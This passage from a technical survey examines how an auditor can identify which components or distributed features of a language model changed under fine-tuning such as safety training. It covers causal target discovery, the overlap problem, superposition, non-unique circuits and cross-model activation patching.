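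Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, use a score instead of separate tests. Their method, DCDI, fits neural networks that predict each variable from its parents. A variable keeps the same predictor across all data sets unless the analyst marks it as a target, in which case it gets a new one. For a candidate graph $\mathcal G$ and a candidate list of targets $\mathcal I$, the score is

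$$\mathcal S(\mathcal G, \mathcal I) = \sup_\phi \sum_k \mathbb E_{p^{(k)}} \log f^{(k)}(X; \mathcal G, \mathcal I, \phi) - \lambda |\mathcal G| - \lambda_R |\mathcal I|.$$

The first term measures how well the best-fitting predictors, with parameters $\phi$, explain data set $k$. The other terms subtract $\lambda$ for each arrow and $\lambda_R$ for each target. Without the target penalty, marking every variable as a target would never lower the score, because an extra predictor can only improve the fit. With the penalty, an unnecessary target lowers the score, while leaving out a real target forces one predictor to fit two different responses.

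Brouillard and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring pair of graph and targets contains exactly the true targets and a graph that is indistinguishable from the true one given the data. They assume unlimited data, no hidden common causes, a form of faithfulness, and predictors flexible enough to match the truth. The analyst must also know which data set is the baseline, and an auditor does.

The proof also requires the charges to be "small enough". When the wiring is known, this means $\lambda_R$ must be smaller than the improvement in fit from marking the least-changed target. Fine-tuning changes most components slightly, so that improvement could be close to zero. Any charge large enough to be useful would then drop real targets. It would act as a threshold for how large a change counts, and the auditor would have to justify that threshold on other grounds.

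### Methods that look for changed noise

Some methods identify a target by a change in its noise. In *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models*, Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2021) consider linear systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$. They define a target as a variable whose noise variance changed. The weights may also change, but a change in weights alone does not make a variable a target.

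Their method compares the inverses of the two covariance matrices, known as precision matrices. The diagonal entry for variable $i$ is

$$\Theta_{ii} = \sigma_i^{-2} + \sum_{j \in \mathrm{ch}(i)} \sigma_j^{-2} B_{ij}^2,$$

where $\mathrm{ch}(i)$ are the variables that $i$ directly causes and $B_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$ with weight 1 and the noise variance of $X_2$ rises from 1 to 4. The entry for $X_2$ drops from 1 to 0.25, but the entry for $X_1$ also drops, from 2 to 1.25. Comparing precision matrices therefore flags targets together with their parents, whereas comparing raw values flags targets together with their descendants. Varıcı and colleagues remove the false alarms by repeating the comparison on selected subsets of variables.

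*Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* extends the idea to nonlinear systems, assuming the functions stay the same across data sets. A neural network recovers the noise terms whose distributions differ between data sets, and independence tests then match each term to a variable. The guarantee requires at least one more data set than there are targets, so with only a base and a tuned model, it covers a single target unless the analyst restricts the form of the functions.

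These methods are a poor match for fine-tuning, which changes functions in a noiseless system. A network's activations also satisfy exact equations, and when those equations are linear, the covariance matrix has no inverse.

*SCOUT* covers changes to noise and to functions, and it also allows feedback loops, in which a variable can indirectly cause itself. Like DCDI, it maximises a penalised measure of fit. Its theorem guarantees the correct targets under similar assumptions, plus the requirement that the system settle into one stable state for each draw of the noise. An auditor doesn't need to allow for loops, because a single pass through a transformer has none. When the model generates text, each new token becomes an input to the next pass, but the influence still runs only forwards in time.

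Its experiments are more informative here. They used simulated systems of ten variables, with one target in each of ten experiments and 1,000 samples per experiment. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the method ranks every true target above every other variable and would be about 0.1 for random guessing.

| Change to the target | Gaussian noise | Exponential noise | Gumbel noise |
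|---|---|---|---|
| Noise shifted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise rescaled | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Function negated | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The method detected changes in noise almost perfectly but did much worse when the target's function changed sign. According to the paper, this is because negating the function altered the data less than shifting or rescaling the noise did. In a further test on systems without loops, most competing methods also did poorly on changed functions, with UT-IGSP scoring between 0.21 and 0.37.

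These scores are not a forecast for neural networks. The simulated analyst did not know the wiring and had to detect each changed function through noise, whereas an auditor knows the wiring and can observe the functions without noise.

### A system without noise

Without noise, faithfulness fails in ordinary cases. In the refusal model with scores $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 10, the only true target is $H_1$, but the estimate $\hat I$ of Squires and colleagues misses it. Both before and after training, $H_1$ must equal $v + 6$ when $H_2$ equals some $v > 0$, and is spread evenly between 0 and 6 when $H_2$ is zero. So wherever the two models' values of $H_2$ overlap, the distribution of $H_1$ given $H_2$ has not changed, and $H_1$ passes the test with $S = \{H_2\}$. The variable $H_2$ also passes given $H_1$, and the output passes given $H_2$. The estimate therefore contains no targets,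 although the tuned model refuses many more requests.

Noise in $H_2$ would have prevented this. $H_2$ would then have been only a rough guide to $H_1$, so doubling the typical values of $H_1$ would have shifted the analyst's best guess about it.

Conditional independence tests, which discovery methods use to find the causal graph, have a similar problem. Given $X$, $H_1$ is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so a test would indicate that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are independent given $X$ even though one directly causes the other.

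Two more assumptions made by Brouillard and colleagues fail. They fit a probability density that is positive everywhere and assume it can match the true one. This requires every combination of values to be possible, but in the refusal model $H_2$ can equal 2 only when $H_1$ equals 8. They also assume that the true densities have finite entropy, but variables related by exact equations have an entropy of minus infinity.

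An auditor who knows how the model's components are connected needs none of these assumptions, because the invariance test becomes a comparison of two functions. If a component receives the same input in both models and its outputs differ by more than rounding error, its function has changed, and one such input is enough to show this. The comparison has no sampling variation, so it doesn't need a significance test.

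Determinism also makes paired runs possible. Anyone with both checkpoints can run them on the same text and attribute every difference in activation to training. Biologists can't do the same with a drug, because they can't measure one cell both with and without it under identical conditions. The text has to be fixed in advance, because if each model generates its own response, their inputs soon differ.

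If paired runs reveal any difference, they always reveal at least one target. The first component, in order of computation, whose output differs must itself have changed, because its inputs are the same in both models. If a developer trained only the upper layers, this component shows where the changes begin. If training changed every layer, the first difference appears almost immediately, and the inputs to later components then differ as well.

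### How many mechanisms change

Researchers in this area often expect interventions to have few targets. In 2021, Bernhard Schölkopf and co-authors named this expectation the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. It holds that a small change in a system's data usually comes from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them at once.

Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, go further and assume exactly one target per intervention. They argue that a single agent could not plausibly make a coordinated change to many mechanisms in a realistic system. Their method fits a model to baseline data, checks how well it predicts each variable after the intervention, and picks the variable whose predictions worsened most as the target.

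Fine-tuning changes several components at once, so a method that assumes a single target would at best return the most-changed component. More targets also make the statistical problem harder. When the maximum number of shifted variables rose from one to five out of ten in *SCOUT*'s experiments, its target score dropped from 1.00 to 0.85 with Gaussian noise and to 0.92 with Gumbel noise.

An auditor who knows the wiring can test each component separately, however many others changed, and so doesn't need to assume sparsity, meaning that there are few targets. Sparsity matters when the data fit several explanations and the analyst prefers the one with the fewest targets. For a trained network, that preference has little support if every altered function counts as a target. But it may still be true that training alters almost every function slightly and only a few of those changes affect a given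 behaviour.

### The overlap problem

The invariance test compares a component's responses to the same inputs, so it needs inputs that occur in both models, a condition called overlap. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of two inputs. With weights $(1, 2)$ it outputs $x_1 + 2x_2$, and with weights $(2, 1)$ it outputs $2x_1 + x_2$. If the inputs have the form $(t, t)$ on every prompt, both versions output $3t$, so training could swap the weights without changing any recorded activation.

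Suppose instead that training also changes earlier components, so that the tuned unit receives inputs of the form $(t, 0)$. Its recorded output is $2t$. At least two histories fit the recordings:

| History of the unit | Base output on $(t, t)$ | Tuned output on $(t, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights were $(2, 1)$ and did not change | $3t$ | $2t$ |
| Weights changed from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$ | $3t$ | $2t$ |

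The unit is a target in one history and not in the other. More recordings of the same kind would not show which history is correct, because the base recordings show only that the two original weights add up to 3. An output of $5t$ on $(t, 0)$ would not prove a change either, because an unchanged unit with weights $(5, -2)$ would produce it and also output $3t$ on $(t, t)$. A score that penalizes each target, as DCDI's does, would favor the history without a change, but only because of the penalty.

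The same reasoning applies to any linear unit. Let $V$ be the set of all weighted sums of the inputs recorded in the base model, and $V'$ the same for the tuned model. The recordings determine the old weights' outputs on $V$ and the new weights' outputs on $V'$. A single set of weights can fit all the recordings unless the old and new weights give different outputs somewhere in the intersection $V \cap V'$. In the example, $V$ is the diagonal line and $V'$ is the horizontal axis. They meet only at zero, where every such unit outputs zero, so recordings of this kind cannot reveal a change.

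If the tuned model's inputs fill the whole plane, the auditor can calculate both new weights and check whether they add up to 3. New weights of $(2, 2)$ would prove that the unit changed, but new weights of $(2, 1)$ would not show whether it did, because the old ones could still have been $(1, 2)$. To find out in that case, the auditor also needs the base model's inputs to vary in both directions.

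These conclusions depend on knowing that the unit is linear. If its function could be anything, the auditor would need exactly matching inputs. Two streams of 4,096 numbers will practically never match once an earlier layer has changed. An assumption about smoothness is a compromise. If the function's output can change by at most $L$ times the distance its input moves, then

$$|f'(h') - f(h)| > L\,\|h' - h\|$$

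proves that the function changed, because a move from $h$ to $h'$ could not have produced so large a difference. The test can only detect changes that are large compared with the distance between the two inputs.

An auditor who knows the architecture also knows the form of each function. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum plus a constant before its nonlinearity. With a 4,096-dimensional input, it has 4,097 unknown numbers, so 4,097 sufficiently varied recordings would determine them all. A modest collection of text contains many more tokens than that. But if the inputs barely vary in some direction, the corresponding weights are hard to recover. In the two-weight example, the outputs before and after the swap differ by $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ by more than 0.001 and the recordings are accurate only to 0.001, the swap is undetectable in practice.

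The overlap problem arises partly because there is no noise. If random disturbances affected $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, the inputs would sometimes leave the diagonal, and with enough data the analyst could tell the two sets of weights apart. The assumption of positive density guarantees this, because it makes every combination of inputs possible in both data sets.

### What each kind of access can establish

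An auditor with only recorded activations can prove that a component changed if it gave different outputs for the same input before and after fine-tuning. When both models ran on the same prompts, the first component in the order of computation whose output differs must have changed. For a component with no such mismatch, the auditor can conclude only that its function is unchanged on the inputs that appear in both sets of recordings. There may be very few of these inputs if fine-tuning changed earlier layers a lot, so a changed component can go undetected because of changes in the layers before it.

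The recordings also have to include each component's inputs. If an auditor records the residual stream after every fourth layer, the test can still assign a change to a block of four layers, but not to a layer within it. Recording only some heads and neurons is worse, because an unrecorded component can influence several recorded ones. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* proves that when there are hidden common causes, its method returns all the observed targets but may also return other variables. Recording the full stream where each component reads it avoids this problem. The task is harder when the variables of interest are hidden features. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) covers that case.

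An auditor who can submit new prompts can collect more varied recordings, but this doesn't guarantee overlap, because there may be no prompt that makes the base unit receive the input $(t, 0)$.

An auditor who can run individual components on chosen inputs can create the overlap directly. Given the input $(1, 0)$, the unit outputs 1 with its old weights and 2 with its new ones, so its weights have changed. For a linear unit with $d$ inputs, testing $d$ linearly independent input vectors determines every weight. If the function's form is unknown, a finite number of trials can reveal a difference but can't rule out differences on untested inputs. The auditor can also add small random disturbances to a component's inputs in both models to supply the variation that noise would have provided.

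It is safer to use inputs that each model actually produced, because an input the auditor makes up may be one that no prompt produces, and a difference there has no effect on any response. Running both versions of the component on both sets of inputs gives the component's own change at $h$ and at $h'$, without any assumption about faithfulness, noise or sparsity. The result holds for the prompts tested but may not hold for others.

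Access to the full weights removes that limit. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives $(2, 1) - (1, 2) = (1, -1)$, so the unit's output differs by $x_1 - x_2$. The auditor learns that the unit changed, how much its output changed on any input, and that the output is unchanged exactly when $x_1 = x_2$. The auditor can also use the weights to prove that a function did not change, for example when training only multiplied a head's query matrix by a constant and divided its key matrix by the same constant. Once the auditor has decided on the boundaries between components, every target is identifiable in the strict sense.

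After ordinary fine-tuning, however, the list would include almost every component. To learn which changes affect refusals, the auditor still has to run the models on text and intervene on their components.

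## When the changed variable is a feature spread over many neurons

The tests in the previous section produce a list of changed components, such as attention heads and neurons. But a model may represent a feature like "this request is dangerous" as a pattern across thousands of neurons, in which case even a complete list of changed neurons may not show the auditor what training changed. To find changed features, the auditor first has to identify the model's features.

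### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Researchers call this superposition. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

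When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the two neurons have activations $(1, 0)$. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. It reads 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two features, whose dot products are both $-\tfrac12$. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, it reads only $\tfrac12$ for each. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It also works better in thousands of dimensions, which have room for very many directions that are almost at right angles to each other and so barely interfere. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, expect the concepts in a language model to far outnumber the thousand or so dimensions of its activations.

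Suppose safety training makes feature 2 active on more prompts and leaves the functions for features 1 and 3 unchanged. The invariance test correctly flags both neurons, because $u_2$ has a non-zero entry for each. But both neurons also carry feature 3, and one carries feature 1, so the auditor can't tell from the flagged neurons which feature the training changed.

If the auditor knew the three directions, the earlier tests would work on features just as they do on neurons. But the architecture doesn't specify these directions, so the auditor no longer knows the variables in advance.

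### Recovering hidden variables from interventions

Causal representation learning studies how to recover hidden causal variables from observations that mix them. The analyst observes $X = f(U)$ but knows neither the hidden variables $U$ nor the mixing function $f$. In a language model, $X$ would be an activation vector, $U$ the features, and $f$ the map from features to activations.

Observations alone don't determine the true variables $U$. If $f$ is a matrix $G$, then $GU = (GM)(M^{-1}U)$ for any invertible matrix $M$, so the mixtures $M^{-1}U$ fit the data as well as $U$ does. Interventions narrow the choice because each one changes the functions of particular variables, and most mixtures would spread those changes over more variables.

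*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Jiaqi Zhang et al., 2023) proves a theorem about soft interventions, the kind that fine-tuning performs. The theorem assumes that each intervention has a single unknown target and that every hidden variable is targeted at least once. With unlimited data, the analyst can then recover which variable each intervention targeted and which variables are upstream of which. The numbering of the variables and each variable's scale and zero point remain arbitrary.

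The theorem needs a stronger form of faithfulness than the one in the previous section, because mixing creates new ways for effects to cancel. Suppose $U_1$ causes $U_2$, with $U_2$ equal to $U_1$ plus noise. One intervention raises $U_1$ by 1, which also raises $U_2$ by 1, and another raises only $U_2$ by 1. An analyst who sees only mixtures could instead take $V_1 = U_2$ and $V_2 = U_2 - U_1$ as the hidden variables. Then the first intervention raises only $V_1$ and the second raises both, as if $V_2$ caused $V_1$, which reverses the causal direction. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that adding multiples of other variables to an affected variable never hides the intervention's effect.

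Zhang and colleagues also cite Chandler Squires and co-authors (2023), who showed that when all the relationships are linear, one hard intervention per hidden variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Another paper they cite, by Brehmer and co-authors (2022), uses pairs of observations of the same underlying case, taken before and after an unknown intervention.

All three results assume that each intervention has only one target, which is very unlikely to be true of fine-tuning. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) allow several unknown targets per intervention.

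| Result | Interventions required | Other main assumptions | Ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Soft, at least one per variable | Polynomial mixing, no cancelling effects | Order, scale and zero point; soft interventions can also leave a variable mixed with its ancestors |
| Squires and co-authors (2023) | Hard, one per variable | Linear causes and linear mixing | Order and scale |
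| Brehmer and co-authors (2022) | Hard, each variable targeted in some pairs | Unrelated noise stays the same within a pair | Order, and an invertible rescaling of each variable |
| Varici and colleagues (2024) | As many linearly independent sets of targets as variables | Linear mixing, sufficiently varied effects | Order and scale if hard; if soft, each variable may also be mixed with its ancestors |
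| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Hard; for any two variables, some intervention targets each without the other | Linear causes and mixing, noise observed at two different scales | Order and scale |

These theorems require the mixing to lose no information, so $X$ needs at least as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, a condition that superposition violates. The mixing must also stay the same across interventions, but fine-tuning can rotate a network's feature directions, as Barez and colleagues report. The theorems also assume no hidden common causes, but all the features in one layer depend on the same prompt.

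### What one training run supplies

A fine-tuning run is one intervention with an unknown and possibly long list of targets. The condition of Varici and colleagues applies to a matrix with one column per run, which has a 1 for every feature the run targets and a 0 for every other feature. With 1,000 features, the matrix must have rank 1,000, which takes at least 1,000 runs. The condition of Lee and colleagues needs far fewer interventions. By a standard counting argument, 13 well-chosen sets of targets can separate 1,000 variables. But their theorem covers only hard interventions, and one run can't satisfy the condition even for two features.

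Two features that always shift together show why. Suppose a model represents dangerous requests in the direction $(1, 0)$ and an apologetic tone in the direction $(0, 1)$. On each prompt, safety training raises both features by the same amount $\delta$, which may vary from prompt to prompt. The activations then change by

$$\delta\,(1, 0) + \delta\,(0, 1) = \delta\,(1, 1).$$

The directions $(3, -1)$ and $(-2, 2)$ also add up to $(1, 1)$, so they explain the changes equally well, as does a single feature in the direction $(1, 1)$. More prompts would only produce more multiples of $(1, 1)$. A second run that raised only the first feature would show which explanation is correct, because its changes would lie along $(1, 0)$.

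Intermediate checkpoints might provide this variation without extra training. If the run raises the danger feature in its first hundred steps and the tone feature later, comparing successive checkpoints reveals the two directions separately. But if both features rise at the same rate, the change between any two checkpoints is just another multiple of $(1, 1)$. Repeating the run with a new random seed would probably change mostly the same features, because the data and objective stay the same.

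Runs on separate subsets of the data are more promising. A developer could train one copy of the base model on curt refusals and another on apologies that accompany helpful answers. The theorem still might not apply, because Varici and colleagues assume that every intervention on a given variable gives it the same new function, and two training runs are unlikely to change a feature in exactly the same way.

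No one seems to have published an attempt to apply these theorems to a set of fine-tuning runs. The closest work may be *Understanding Catastrophic Interference* (2025), which studies how to identify hidden variables when the data distribution shifts and drops the requirement that the mixing stay the same.

### Learning from sparse differences

One pair of models can still supply some variety, because training may shift different features on different prompts. Two existing methods use this kind of variety, though both study a single model rather than a pair.

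A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Joshi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees these directions match the model's real concepts. Their alternative, the sparse shift autoencoder, rebuilds the difference between two activations. Two descriptions of a pair of glasses, for instance, might differ in colour and texture but not in shape. If $z = Ac$ is the activation for a text with concept values $c$, the difference between two texts is $\delta^z = A\,\delta^c$, and concepts that don't vary drop out. The method learns an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ by solving

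$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta^z)\|_0 \le \beta,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries, so $\beta$ limits the average number of concepts that the method may use per difference.

In the two-feature example, suppose some pairs differ only in danger, some only in tone and some in both. The wrong directions $(3, -1)$ and $(-2, 2)$ can still reproduce every difference, but they need two features to express a shift along $(1, 0)$, where the true directions need one. The limit on the average therefore excludes them. Joshi and colleagues prove that this works in general, up to the order and scale of the concepts, under four assumptions:

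- The model encodes concepts linearly.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The differences span all the varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one without the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The second assumption covers only the concepts that vary, so the total number of concepts can exceed the number of dimensions. This makes the method more compatible with superposition than the theorems above are.

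Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They measured the correlation between learned and true concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On synthetic word pairs with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and Google's public sparse autoencoders scored 0.58. On a dataset about refusal, the data most like safety training, their method scored 0.62 and the autoencoders scored 0.61, while a linear probe with access to the labels scored 0.90.

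Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, group prompts by how the model responds. They assume that, for each concept, changing that concept alone is enough to move some prompts from one group to another. They also assume that the probability of each response depends log-linearly on the concepts. Under these assumptions, their method recovers the concepts up to order and scale. In a case study, they divided prompts for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B into three groups by probability of refusal. The method found two dimensions, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no known true concepts to check this result against, and they describe the first assumption as hard to verify.

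Both methods compare different inputs to one model, whereas an auditor would compare two models on the same input. Suppose the base model encodes its concepts as $Ac$ and the tuned model as $A'c'$. The difference is

$$A'c' - Ac = A(c' - c) + (A' - A)\,c'.$$

The first term is the change in concept values that a sparse shift autoencoder is meant to recover. The second appears if training moved the directions, in which case a feature can seem to shift whenever it is active, even if its value is the same in both models. The guarantee carries over only if $A' = A$, at least for the active features. (Crosscoders, a type of dictionary that a later section covers, give each feature a separate direction in each model.)

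The fourth assumption is also doubtful here. It requires that, for any two changed features, training shifts one without the other on some prompts. If training shifts almost every feature slightly on every prompt, just as it shifts almost every weight slightly, no such prompts exist. The method of Goyal and colleagues also assumes a fixed relationship between concepts and behaviour, which safety training may change, for example by lowering the level of danger at which the model refuses.

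Even if every assumption held, the method would list features whose values differ between the two models, and some of those differences would come from changes in earlier layers. An auditor could exclude these by giving the base and tuned versions of a layer the same input $h$ and applying the sparse method to the difference between their outputs, $f'(h) - f(h)$, over many inputs.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

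Many researchers instead look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that reproduce some behaviour without the rest of the network. An auditor could try to find the refusal circuit in each model and compare the two, but this works only if each model has just one such circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of a network's behavior are unique, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations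 per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number but didn't make the explanation unique.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the problem to superposition. If many connections each add a small amount to the same output, many different subsets of them have nearly the same sum. Those subsets all produce the same answer as long as the model's decision has some margin.

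*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that the problem persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, though toy networks might exaggerate it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) agreed on a behaviour but were not functionally interchangeable, so further tests might rule some of them out.

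*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example where such tests succeed. Two internal nodes, A and B, both carry the input, and either one can switch the output on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. If an experimenter forces A on while the input is off, the output comes on, but the circuit containing only B predicts that it stays off. After the same test on B, only the circuit with both nodes fits the results.

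An auditor comparing checkpoints who happened to find A in the base model and B in the tuned model would think the mechanism had moved, even if training had changed nothing. Thresholds can mislead in a similar way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest number of attention heads that carry the answer when a model works out which of two named people receives an object. In one language model, this number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, although accuracy held steady. The count depends on whether a set of heads passes a fixed success rate, so a slight change near that rate can look like a new circuit.

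He and colleagues also show that weaker claims can be reliable. For example, the claim that some set of at most three heads is sufficient can be true even if several such sets exist. They tested 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and certified 220 of them with a limited number of interventions.

Méloux and colleagues themselves question whether explanations have to be unique, since one that predicts and controls behaviour may be good enough. That standard is reasonable for steering a model but less helpful for finding what a training run changed, because two explanations can predict the same refusals and still differ on which part changed.

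### Alignment maps that fit too easily

Another approach, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. The network does if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Because features may not correspond to single neurons, researchers learn an alignment map, an invertible function that converts activations to new coordinates. They replace the coordinates for one variable with those from another prompt, convert the result back to activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

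Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it. The proof chiefly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Because the activations differ for every input, a sufficiently complex map can treat each input as a special case.

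In their experiments, flexible maps matched an algorithm for the two-names task almost perfectly, even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model. An auditor who fitted a flexible map to the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning could therefore find the same algorithm in both, regardless of what fine-tuning had changed.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but distinguish implementing an algorithm from explaining behaviour. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the model does on new inputs and after further fine-tuning, and that a contrived map is unlikely to do so. Sutter and colleagues likewise note that their proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs.

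Limiting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but a linear map can still find false features. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and a separate neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the verb, as if gender controlled it. The paper also reports similar false features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

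An auditor can partly guard against this by fitting a linear map on the base model, freezing the map, and testing it on the tuned model with new prompts. If the frozen map still works, the tuned model has probably kept whatever the map captured. If it fails, either the algorithm has changed or training has rotated the directions that encode it, and the auditor needs further interventions to tell which.

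## Swapping activations and layers between the two models

An auditor who has both checkpoints can also copy activations from one model to the other without first finding features or circuits. In cross-model activation patching, the auditor runs the tuned model on a prompt and records one component's activation, then runs the base model on the same prompt with that component's activation replaced by the recorded value. If the base model now refuses a request it would otherwise have answered, the tuned activation is enough to cause the refusal. Patching the base model's activation into the tuned model tests whether the tuned model stops refusing without its own activation.

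To compare components, *Weight Patching* divides the effect of each patch by the whole difference between the two models. Let $F(M, x)$ be a score for how model $M$ behaves on prompt $x$, and let $\tilde M_c$ be the base model with the tuned activation of component $c$ written in. The normalised restoration is

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\tilde M_c, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right].$$

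A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it reproduced the tuned model's score. Values outside this range are possible. Prompts on which the two models score almost the same can distort the average, because the denominator is close to zero.

The right score depends on the training run. For preference training, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches one whole layer at a time and uses as its score the log-probability of the response people preferred minus that of the one they rejected. An unlearning depth score, covered in a later section, also relies on patching between models.

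If the auditor replaces the entire residual stream at every position in the text, the receiving model's earlier layers no longer affect its output. The result is a hybrid with the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of the other. This operation is known as model stitching, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, treats it as a special case of patching.

### The entity-tracking study

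Researchers had already patched activations within one model, copying them from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) kept the prompt the same and copied activations between the original and fine-tuned models. They wanted to find out why fine-tuning on arithmetic had made Meta's open model Llama-7B better at an unrelated task.

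The task was to keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt states that the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on for seven boxes. The model then has to complete "Box F contains the". Random guessing gives 14 per cent accuracy. Llama-7B scored 66 per cent, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both scored 82 per cent.

Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's accuracy on their own. Some of these heads compute the position of the right object and pass it to a final group, the value fetchers, which use it to look up the object. The same 72 heads reached 73 per cent accuracy in Goat-7B and 72 per cent in FLoat-7B, so most of the original circuit still worked after fine-tuning.

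Prakash and colleagues then patched each group's activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers' activations alone raised its accuracy to the level of the tuned models, and patching those of the heads that transmit the position also raised it substantially. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

However, the experiment does not show that training changed the value fetchers. They come last in the circuit, so their activations include any improvement that earlier heads made. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the improvement arose because the shared heads encode the information better and additional heads contribute. The circuits they found in the arithmetic models had 175 heads, which is why they suggest that additional heads play a part.

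### What a successful patch shows

The refusal model from the first section, where training doubled $H_1$ but did not change the function for $H_2$, has the same ambiguity. On a request with a score of 5, only the tuned model refuses.

| Patch into the base model | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | comply |
| Tuned value of $H_1$ | 10 | 4 | refuse |
| Tuned value of $H_2$ | 5 | 4 | refuse |

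Both patches restore the refusal completely, but only $H_1$ is a target. A successful patch shows that the tuned activation carries the effect at that point in the network. The component itself may have changed, or it may have passed on a change from earlier components. Copying the component's weights instead of its activation excludes changes from earlier components, because the copied weights then act on the base model's own inputs.

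Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give an example in which the location of the weight changes is known. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" using low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to otherwise frozen weights. The base model answers correctly when the month's number plus the offset is at most 12, but its accuracy over sums up to 96 is only 36.3 per cent. They trained one adapter, in layer 3, on correct answers. They trained another, in layer 4, to arrange the model's internal representations of the month and the offset in circles, with no reward for correct answers. The adapters raised accuracy to 71.9 and 73.3 per cent respectively.

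They then compared activations at layer 18, at the last token of each prompt. For every prompt they subtracted the base activation $h$ from the tuned activation $h'$, and they used a singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions along which the differences were largest. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V_k$, the patch is

$$h \leftarrow V_k V_k^\top h' + (I - V_k V_k^\top)\,h.$$

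It takes the tuned model's values along the chosen directions and keeps the base model's values along all others.

| Patch into the base model at layer 18 | Accuracy, answer-trained adapter | Accuracy, geometry-trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 16 random directions | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Top difference direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Top 16 difference directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
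| Top 64 difference directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| No patch, tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% |

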